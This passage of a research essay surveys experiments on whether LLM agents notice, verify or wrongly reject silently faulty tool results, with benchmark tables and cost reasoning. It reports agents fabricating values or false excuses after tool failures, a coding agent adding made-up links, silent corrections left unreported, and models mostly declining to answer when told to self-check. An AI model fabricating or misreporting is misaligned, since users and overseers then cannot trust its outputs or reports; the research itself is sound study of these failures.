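Stopping early saves queries only on faulty counts, because a correct count must pass every test. If 1% of counts are faulty, stopping early barely changes the average number of queries. The extra queries also bring diminishing returns. If catching a faulty count saves €300, then at a 1% fault rate the two queries that test the last condition are worth up to €1.32 each, but the remaining three or so are worth only about 9 cents each. Even 9 cents is far more than most queries cost.

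Verification calls often cause bigger problems than their price. If a service limits how many requests it accepts, five extra queries per reading can use up that allowance, and the agent's real requests start to fail. Dip and colleagues couldn't finish testing one of their 15 research APIs because of such a limit. Each result also takes up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Checks can be wrong too, and the judge model in the table flagged about 14% of fault-free runs as suspect, even though its input included the results of the harness's own queries.

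### When blind repetition does better

Repeating a call is the simplest check, and it sometimes works better than more careful ones. Dip and colleagues compared a program that sent every call twice with a harness that repeated a call only when the result failed a check. When the fault affected only the first call, agents completed 48% of tasks with the selective harness and 60% when every call was repeated. When the fault lasted for two calls, the figures were 46% and 56%, although the researchers had predicted that the selective harness would do better in that case.

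The likely reason is that blind repetition doesn't need to detect faults. On these tasks, the selective harness could repeat only the calls that its learned rules flagged. But it repeated bookings, payments and messages only about a tenth as often as blind repetition did. Blind repetition therefore makes sense for calls that only read data and use few resources, when faults tend to be brief and no good detector exists.

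### Agents that decide when to check

Several recent systems let the agent, or a small program beside it, decide whether a call is worth making. Most of them deal with tool calls in general, but the same question applies to verification calls.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) judges each call by whether the model needs help, how much the tool improves the answer and whether the gain justifies the cost. Four of the seven models tested made redundant calls and performed worse. Instructions may not fix this. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts gave only limited control, whether they discouraged unnecessary calls or asked the model to reason first about the need for a tool. On hard tasks, each call avoided this way reduced accuracy a lot. A simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activity cut unnecessary calls while preserving accuracy on those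 tasks. That activity apparently contained information about whether a tool was needed, which the models did not use when deciding to call one.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) apply Howard's idea to agents that answer questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. They define the value of a call as the probability of a correct final answer with the call minus the probability without it. Nobody can observe both, since in each run the agent either makes the call or skips it. As a substitute, they made the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The tool's result turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls, turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%, and did neither in the other 78.3%.

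That last figure doesn't show that most calls were wasted, since checking the supplier's page leaves the valve order unchanged 93% of the time and is still worth €90. It is more worrying that harmful calls were almost as common as helpful ones.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict, before each call, whether it would correct a wrong answer. With one of their two models, the classifier reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Across both models, it cut token costs to 64–69% of the original level with little change in average accuracy. But its training labels mark calls that confirm a right answer as useless, so a similar classifier might learn to skip verification calls that are worth making.

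*LocalAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to teach an agent when to verify. A correct final answer earns most of the reward. A smaller part encourages the agent to use tools on examples labelled as needing them and to hold back on the others. Repeated calls always receive the lowest tool reward. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from getting stuck in a loop, but it would also discourage the agent from repeating a call to check whether a strange value persists.

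When an agent has a fixed budget, every call it uses for checking is one it can't use for anything else. If it has three calls left and five doubtful readings, it should choose the checks with the highest value per call, and only if they are worth more than using those calls to continue the task. Strong models are often bad at this. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which every tool had a price and every task had a spending limit. The models frequently overspent through repeated retries and fruitless exploration, even when they received a budget update after each call.

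Other systems build the budget into the agent's planning. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) presents one that adjusts its plan and how much it verifies to the number of calls remaining, and reports better results for the same cost. The system in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining calls and tokens at every step. It counts a successful tool call as one unit and a failed call as zero. A silent fault looks like a success, so the agent would use up budget getting the wrong value and use more to check it.

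### The case for checking everything

The best argument for checking every reading is that an agent can't tell which ones need it. An agent that checks only surprising readings will miss a stale price of €40, because €40 looks normal. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary €40 readings hides a rise to €400, and missing that rise would cost the agent €5,000. A perfect check is then worth up to 50 cents on every such reading. That justifies a query that costs a cent, but a phone call would cost too much.

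Panthi and Abdelfattah tested something close to this. Their program was supposed to follow each reading from a tool with a known substitute by calling the substitute as well. Across 114 pairs of runs, it completed 30 tasks when set to always verify and 27 when not. That gain of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from −2.6 to 7.9. The program also made only 19 verification reads in the whole experiment, and the researchers designed the experiment after seeing related results. The test was too small to show whether checking everything helps.

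In theory, a check that takes no time or compute can't make a decision worse on average, because the agent can ignore the result. In practice, language models often fail to give a result the right weight. In a sample of tool outputs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent already had the right answer in 309 cases where the output was wrong, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them. This is a rough estimate, because a model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its judgments disagreed on 35% of cases. Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings had mixed effects even on tasks without faults, where five runs succeeded only with the warnings and five only without them.

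The largest loss occurred when Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to check the count identity themselves. The models almost stopped giving wrong counts under silent faults, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. When the harness ran the same check and passed correct counts through unchanged, fault-free accuracy was 98%. An exact check run outside the model can therefore cover every count without this loss, as long as the extra queries are practical.

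Even when there is a fault, acting on such a check can mean losing a correct answer, because some faults leave the answer correct. The researchers tested seven other models on tasks that asked for a list of records, with types of fault they had not designed for. Without any check, the models gave the right list 57% of the time and a wrong one 38% of the time. When the harness withheld every result that failed the check, these figures fell to 7% and 12%. The researchers calculated that withholding these results is worthwhile only if a wrong list does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a right list does good.

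## Whether language models notice silently wrong results

An agent that checks only doubtful readings must first recognize which ones are doubtful. An error message makes this easier, but a silent fault leaves the agent with only the value itself, so it must notice that the value conflicts with something else it knows or has read. Researchers have tested whether language models notice such conflicts by secretly altering tool results and recording what the models do next.

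### A broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each one to a model together with a calculator's answer. They corrupted the answer by replacing one digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, so a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have long since overtaken. With the broken calculator, a model's accuracy fell up to 47 points below its best accuracy without a tool. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and make up a justification for it.

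The researchers then added a disclaimer to the prompt, telling the model that the tool can sometimes be wrong and asking it to verify the tool's output. The table shows accuracy with the broken calculator.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, with disclaimer | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 89% |
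| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The disclaimer helped GPT-3.5 and Command-R+ a lot. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had less room to improve, and Command-R improved only when it reasoned step by step.

To get a sum right despite a broken calculator, a model has to reject the calculator's answer and work out the correct one. Sun and colleagues tested the rejection step on its own by mixing the 300 wrong answers with 300 correct ones and asking models only whether to accept each. GPT-4 judged between 91% and 97% of them correctly, depending on the prompt, and Command-R between 59% and 80%. Without a disclaimer, GPT-3.5 and Command-R mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, but with one they also rejected many correct answers. Most errors under step-by-step reasoning were also rejections of correct answers, because the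 model had miscopied the sum and then compared the calculator's answer with the answer to a different sum.

The models differed in which errors they spotted most easily. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did best on flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R on answers of the wrong magnitude, and Command-R+ on a wrong last digit. Overall, the number of changed characters predicted rejection much better than the size of the numerical error did. If the right answer is 123, then 119 is only 4 away but has two wrong digits, while −123 is 246 away but differs by one character. Flipped signs are an exception to this pattern, since two of the models caught them best. Every model's rejection rate dropped sharply when the correct answer was above a million. Models also caught more errors in sums they could solve themselves, although the larger models caught most errors even in sums they couldn't.

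The purchasing agent can't calculate a valve's price, so a test without arithmetic is closer to its situation. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge two tools used by a simulated household robot, one that names the objects in an image and one that picks the robot's next move. The models scored between 40 and 69 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found.

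More recent models do better on math problems but still accept wrong results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. With working tools, both models got every graded problem right. When the researchers falsified a single tool result, accuracy fell to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Sonnet 5. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 trials, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

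### Faults in the middle of a longer task

An agent usually encounters a fault while working on another task. Kraishan tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 24 tasks in which an agent books travel, trades shares, controls a car or manages files over several requests from a user. In each trial, a program between the agent and its tools introduced one fault. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a wrong value in the right format. To produce a wrong value, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

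By October 2026, Kraishan had run 1,920 trials with six models from three families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. In 226 trials the fault planned for a tool never took effect, mostly because the agent didn't call that tool, leaving 1,694 trials. A separate language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the affected call, its result and the agent's next words. It wasn't told whether there had been a fault.

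| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters for reading the one above it. Agents reported a problem in more than a quarter of the trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be complaints they would have made anyway. If agents complain at that rate whether or not there is a fault, the share of silent faults they really noticed is

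(58.8% − 26.8%) / (100% − 26.8%) ≈ 44%

and the same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

The three kinds of explicit error call for different responses, yet agents noticed each of them in 91% to 92% of trials. Timeouts are the fairest comparison for wrong values because both typically occurred at the second step, and agents noticed timeouts 33 percentage points more often. Kraishan concludes that agents react mainly to error messages and much less to whether the returned value makes sense. An agent can notice an error by reading the message, but to notice a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as the size of the car's tank when the tool reports more fuel than the tank can hold.

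Other experiments support this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that couldn't answer the user's question. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, the model never misled the user when the result had an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with the word "REDACTED" in brackets, 45.3% of replies asserted a value or gave a false excuse for not having one. The word "REDACTED" isn't a plausible value, so the status field seems to have mattered a lot. But this experiment measured honesty, and a model could notice the redaction and still mislead the user.

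*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on real files and databases, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The most harmful of the nine faults was a result with part of the data missing, which led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. For example, an agent gave a revenue total of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. To check that the content of the result was responsible, the study kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when a message said the data was unavailable.

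Kaynar and colleagues found that agents mostly didn't struggle with faults. When the data came back partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. The researchers call this "silent ingestion".

### Reasoning and what the agent writes

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also compares each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart on the same tasks and faults. The table shows the differences in percentage points, and a negative number means the reasoning model's rate was lower.

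| Family | Noticed the problem | Changed its next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All three | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Only Qwen's differences in noticing and acting are reliable on their own. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Still, the differences go in the same direction across model families, and reasoning models were no better at recovering.

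Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When they removed the step in which agents reason before acting, the share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data was partial. But they compared some reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan tested whether a longer deliberation phase adds anything. Kraishan's ordinary models could still comment on a result before acting.

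Part of the conflict may also come from how Kraishan measured noticing. The judge could rely only on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and said nothing counted as having missed it. Reasoning models changed their next action more often but reported fewer problems. Some of them may have noticed faults silently, or they may simply have acted more, and the data fit both explanations. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with a human coder on 85.9% of 92 trials (kappa 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

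Language models sometimes correct a wrong tool result without saying so. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that was wrong in 15% of calls. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy, and got the problem right. It made at least one such silent correction in 9 of 30 runs and repeated a calculation in 2, while Claude Sonnet 5 made at least one in 6 of 30 and repeated a calculation in 5. An automatic detector that looks for repeated calls or phrases such as "double-check" misses corrections like the one in the 2 × 3 run. When people reviewed the detectors' labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29.

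We can't tell from such a run whether the model detected the error or never processed the calculator's answer. It may have continued with its own answer of 6 for 2 × 3.

### How much silent faults cost

In Kraishan's trials, a wrong value hardly changed the agent's final state. Language models vary between runs, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a silent fault, the rate was 60.4%. Another benchmark from 2026 shows a steep drop instead.

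*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark, ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each fault was either explicit, such as a "404" error, or silent, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each was also either brief, so that repeating the call fixed it, or lasting, so that the agent had to use a different tool or, if there was none, give up. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

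| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, brief | Explicit, lasting | Silent, brief | Silent, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning told the model that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. It raised GPT-5.5's average over the four kinds of fault from 31.2% to 43.6%.

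The two benchmarks disagree sharply mainly because they count different things as success. ToolMaze puts the fault in a tool the task depends on, so the agent usually fails unless it gets the right value. Kraishan compared the final state of the environment (its files, bookings and settings). If the agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user, that state doesn't change, so the run can count as recovered even though the user got a false answer.

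ToolMaze's low scores also combine failures to notice a fault with failures to respond to it well. An agent that told the user about the negative stock count and stopped would fail most of these tasks despite noticing the fault. ToolMaze therefore also measures how often an agent that met a fault took a valid way out. With the warning, the average over all models was about 81% for brief explicit faults and 28% for brief silent ones. For lasting faults, the averages were 38% and 18%. The gap between explicit and silent faults averages 37 points, but it is smaller for lasting faults because agents already handle those badly when the tool reports an error, so the rate has less room to fall when the fault is silent.

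Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models from several developers are thin evidence for a trend, and the recovery figure covers explicit faults as well as silent ones. If the trend holds, larger models will tend to look more capable in ordinary use without becoming much better at handling bad readings.

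Agents show a similar pattern in data analysis. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) reports that agents completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when tool results were correct, and 26 to 39 percentage points fewer when the results were altered. Those agents ran on a GPT model. In a wider test, nearly all combinations of model and agent software also did worse, including combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some alterations swapped labels but not amounts, so recomputing the total would not reveal them, just as the count identity misses faults that keep the sum right.

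### When telling the model to be careful helps

The disclaimer about the broken calculator raised accuracy by up to 35 points, and ToolMaze's warning more than quadrupled Claude Sonnet 4.6's success under silent faults. Kraishan added a similar line to the prompt, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of silent faults did not improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6% for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

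Kraishan suggests that the calculator test was easier because the model had only one output to judge, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out. That is probably part of the reason, but the warning helped ToolMaze's agents even though they were in the middle of tasks too.

The wording may matter more. Sun et al. and Zhu et al. both told the model that its tools might be wrong. Kraishan's line gave no reason for doubt, and the prompt already told the agent to keep working towards its goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. A model that accepts a wrong value will probably also find that the value is what it expected. Another difference is that the models in the calculator test could redo the sum, while an agent that receives a wrong account balance has nothing to recompute. The older models also had more room to improve. For direct answers, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's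 score by 30 points and GPT-4's by 6. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a guess.

Asking a model to be honest doesn't help with a fault it hasn't noticed. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. With that instruction, confident wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% of runs where the system denied access to a file, but went from 38% to 40% of runs where data was partly missing.

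Sethi and colleagues had much more success with one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Misleading replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The sentence makes the model commit to a judgement and lets it report a failure instead of a value. In these tests, however, the tool never returned anything usable, so the model could detect the failure just by reading the output. I would expect a smaller effect on a wrong but well-formed price of €400, where reading the output isn't enough to detect the error.

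Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also had the program ask Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, after they submitted an answer, to check their reasoning and tool use and submit again. Accuracy with a falsified tool result rose to 100% for both models. When a checking tool was optional, the models used it in only 7 of 54 trials for one kind of check and 19 of 55 for another, and accuracy stayed at 79% to 85%. Errors were easy to correct in the required check because the problems were simple enough to solve without tools and the fault affected only one call. In 11 of 55 trials the model repeated the call and received the right value, which would not have worked with a lasting fault.

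A sceptical prompt can fail even when the model has good evidence of its own. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-30B images that contained a certain object and added a false report that a detector had found none. The model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible when the report was correct, but 14% when it was false. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict what it sees raised the 14% figure only to 46%.

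A program outside the model can also flag a suspect result or withhold it. A flag alone often isn't enough. In Dip and colleagues' tests, 70% of answers after a warning were still wrong unless the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer.

### Right answers from wrong evidence

In some experiments, agents usually recover from wrong tool results. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from runs in which an agent had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The study replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of the runs that could be judged still ended in the right answer. But 54.8% of the judged runs, nearly two thirds of the correct ones,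 reached it without ever saying that the earlier evidence was wrong.

GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the type of alteration, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice false evidence that was fluently written.

An agent can reach the right answer without mentioning the error in at least three ways. It may have noticed the error and corrected it without comment, as Claude Opus 4.8 may have done with 2 × 3. It may have known the answer from training, which is likely for some questions about Wikipedia. Or a later search may have returned the true fact, and the agent used the latest result. The agent noticed the error only in the first case, but all three get the same score if the score is based on final answers.

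An agent that recovers from a wrong result by luck, without noticing the error, can fail when the same error recurs. Suppose the price tool wrongly returns €400, and the purchasing agent then happens to open a recent invoice that lists the price as €40. It orders at €40 without comparing the two figures, and an evaluation would count this as a successful recovery. The next time the tool makes this error, there is no invoice, so the agent relies on the €400 figure and buys from a rival that charges more than €40.

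HotpotQA is also a favourable test. The model could answer the questions, since all the runs had succeeded before the alteration, and every later tool call returned an unaltered result. Adeniji and colleagues built a less favourable chemistry task, in which five open-weight models had to look up the energies of molecules and calculate with them. The models couldn't know these values in advance. Several had re-checked the same calculator on arithmetic problems, but none re-checked it here. Perhaps models are less likely to notice a strange result when they have no rough idea of what the answer should be.

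Kraishan's trials don't clearly show that noticing a fault helps an agent recover from it. The recovery rate was 55.6% when the agent had noticed the fault and 55.7% when it hadn't, but this comparison is misleading because silent faults were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from by this measure. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3 and could be due to chance.

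### What the token probabilities register

An agent's writing doesn't reliably show what it has noticed, so another approach is to look at the model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities also measure how unexpected a given text is to the model. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, used this measure to test whether Qwen3-8B registers a wrong tool result as soon as it arrives.

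For a tool result *x* of *n* tokens and a context *c*, they calculate the average surprise per token,

S(*x* | *c*) = −(1/*n*) log P(*x* | *c*)

They measure how surprising the result is, once with only the tool's description as context and once with the whole conversation added. The first figure is high if the result looks wrong for that kind of tool. The second minus the first, called G, shows how much the conversation changes the surprise. Normally the conversation makes a result easier to predict, so G is negative, as it was for all 53 correct results in the test. A result that contradicts the conversation should push G up towards zero.

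The tasks came from a simulated shop's customer service. Xu and colleagues altered the results of a tool that looks up an order. They replaced the result with an error message, changed the customer's payment identifier to another valid-looking one, or changed the order's status to another permitted one.

| Altered result | More surprising from the tool's description alone | Conversation adds surprise (G rises) |
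|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

G would rise by chance in about half of the cases, so the wrong status left no clear trace. The wrong identifier did, because the true identifier was already in the conversation in 31 of the 37 cases. G rose in 30 of those 31 cases and in none of the other 6. The wrong status had no earlier value to contradict it, because the customer had described the order in ordinary words or the contradiction followed only from the shop's rules.

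A wrong result can leave a signal in the model's probabilities without changing what the model does. After the wrong identifier, the model's most likely next action never changed. After an error message, the most likely action changed 28 times, and 16 of those changes were to reading the order again or looking something else up. The wrong status left little trace in G, but it changed the most likely action 15 times. None of those changes led to a check, and 9 led to an action that alters the order.

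If the same holds for prices, a €400 reading would register as odd if the agent's context contained last week's price of €40, but not otherwise. Even then, the signal wouldn't show whether the reading or the old price is wrong. The evidence also comes from only one small model on one kind of task, in a replayed conversation where the model took no actions of its own.

### Noticing a fault without identifying it

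An agent that knows something is wrong may still respond badly because it has misjudged the cause. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines this with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks that always remain solvable. Of the twelve models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best, solving 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

| Fault | Example | Tasks solved, average of the twelve models |
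|---|---|---|
| Changed output format | The value arrives with a unit attached | 58% |
| Outdated description | The tool now uses a different unit or field name | 42% |
| Failed execution | The call times out | 33% |
| Conflicting sources | Two tools disagree | 32% |
| Garbled request | An argument gets lost on the way to the tool | 26% |

Agents did poorly even though some of these faults produce clear errors. After the first failed call, every model's most common response was to call the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs. Retrying is the right response to a timeout, but it doesn't help when an argument goes missing every time. How often a model retried had little to do with its score.

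To find out why the agents failed, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 tasks. When an agent failed a task, they either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without that information. The explanation raised the share of tasks solved by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 for the extra rounds alone. GPT-5.4 Mini solved 84.0% of tasks with the explanation and 52.0% with only the extra rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77.5% and 53.5%.

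The researchers conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. The comparison supports this, because both groups got to try again but only one got the diagnosis. It doesn't separate the benefit of noticing the fault from the benefit of identifying it, because the diagnosis revealed both that there was a fault and what it was. In practice, an agent wouldn't even get to try again, because nobody would tell it that its first answer was wrong.

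### Evidence on the newest models

The newest models in these fault experiments are Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For later models, the closest evidence comes from programming. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests how well models review items that they must accept or reject, some of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong items accepted | Correct items rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
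| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1 |

The score is 100 minus both error rates. A perfect reviewer would get 100, and one that guessed would get about 0, however often it said "reject". A detection rate alone can mislead. GPT-6 Astra catches far more wrong items than Claude Opus 5.5, but it does barely better than chance because it also rejects more than half of the correct ones. Reviewing code is a different task from noticing a wrong price, so these rates don't carry over to tool readings.

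## When agents reject or ignore results that are true

In the fault experiments, a model does better by doubting its tools. But if the valve really costs €400 now, the agent has to believe the price tool. Sticking to €40 is the false alarm that cost €5,000 in the earlier example. An agent can make this mistake by rejecting the reading, perhaps as a glitch in the feed, or by ignoring it, as if the tool had returned nothing new.

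In the experiments on silent faults, some models also rejected correct calculator answers, and Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. But most of those correct results were unsurprising. A harder test is a result that is both true and surprising, such as the soil sensor readings that were caused by rain but that fault detectors misclassified as sensor faults.

### Expectations that date from training

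A language model gets most of its expectations from text that ends at a cut-off date, and its weights normally stay the same after training. If something has changed since the cut-off, a correct tool result can look like an error. The simplest example is the current date, which is later than every model's cut-off.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes the model's reasoning about files dated 2025. The dates were correct, but the model attributed them to "a system clock issue on the user's machine". When the user who posted it asked the model what day it was, it apologised for its error and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

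Gemini 3 made a similar mistake in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. According to the news site Storyboard18, it kept insisting that it was still 2024, the year its training data ended. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accused Karpathy of trickery. It rejected his evidence of the date but accepted the date once it had access to live information.

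A model can also avoid the conflict by deciding that the text in front of it is fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini 3 doing this while editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The problem continued into 2026. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that a coding agent added made-up links to a website and then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future.

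These are anecdotes about one company's models, so they don't show how common the problem is. A harness can prevent this mistake by putting the date in the prompt, but it can't list every price that has changed since training.

### Results that contradict what the model remembers

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, measures how often models ignore a tool result that conflicts with their expectations. The benchmark has 750 trap tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each task, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model is likely to remember. The model must then answer without calling the tool again. Soni counts the result as ignored if the answer doesn't use it.

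The table shows 7 of the 19 models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Never called the tool | Called it and ignored the result | Share of calls with an ignored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
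| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 38.3% |

Apart from the two Llama models, every model ignored the tool's result in fewer than 6% of tasks. Every model except the smaller Llama failed to call the tool more often than it ignored the result. For an agent with outdated beliefs, not calling the tool has much the same effect as ignoring it, because the agent never sees the result that would correct those beliefs.

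The rate varied a lot by subject. Among the 17 models other than Llama, the median was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered stock prices and company values may interfere with models' use of the tool's figures, which would be a problem for a purchasing agent. But these two medians come from a simple program that sometimes counts a correct paraphrase as an ignored result. The program and two judge models also agreed least on finance.

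*ToolFailBench* and the silent-fault tests score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In both, a tool returns a well-formed value that conflicts with the model's expectations. A model that rejects such values fails *ToolFailBench* but would pass the broken-calculator test. If it accepted every value instead, it would never ignore a result in *ToolFailBench*, but it would also accept every silent fault.

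### Seeing a result without taking it in

Besides beliefs from outdated training data, agents also cling to what they expected their own last action to do, as Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. The study used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In its main example, an agent looking for a knife goes to a table and receives a list of objects that includes a knife. It then reasons that it still needs to find one and goes to search a drawer.

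They call this observational neglect. It occurred in 20% of an untrained agent's failed runs and 10% of its successful runs. The figures were 77% and 7% for an agent trained on example runs, and 70% and 7% for one trained by reinforcement learning.

To see what the agents believed, the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions such as whether the key was in the box. A model gives each possible first word of its answer a score, so they calculated

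β(*h*, *q*) = [score of "yes" − score of "no", after history *h*] − [the same difference with no history]

Subtracting the second term removes any general tendency to answer yes to question *q*. A positive β means the agent leans towards yes. In 100 cases of neglect, the agents had no strong belief before they acted. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned clearly towards the wrong answer. The result moved them back only slightly, and on average they were still wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a plain description of the true situation, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks.

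In their remedy, the agent first writes down what it expected its last action to produce, then states whether the observation confirms or contradicts that, and finally rewrites a short summary of what it believes. The summary replaces the full history in later steps. In the researchers' formula, the model can already see the observation when it writes down its expectation, so the expectation is not a true prediction.

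The three-step procedure raised success rates in all the main comparisons across three simulated environments. The average gain was 3.3 percentage points when the researchers only changed the prompt of DeepSeek V3.2, and 10.4 points when they trained small models to use the procedure. The gain doesn't seem to come just from more thinking. In one comparison, the model succeeded in 46.3% of tasks when asked to reflect several times, and in 49.8% when it used the procedure, with slightly fewer tokens. The procedure also needn't slow the agent down. A small model using it wrote almost four times as much per turn, but had less to read and needed fewer turns, so its reasoning time per task fell by about a quarter.

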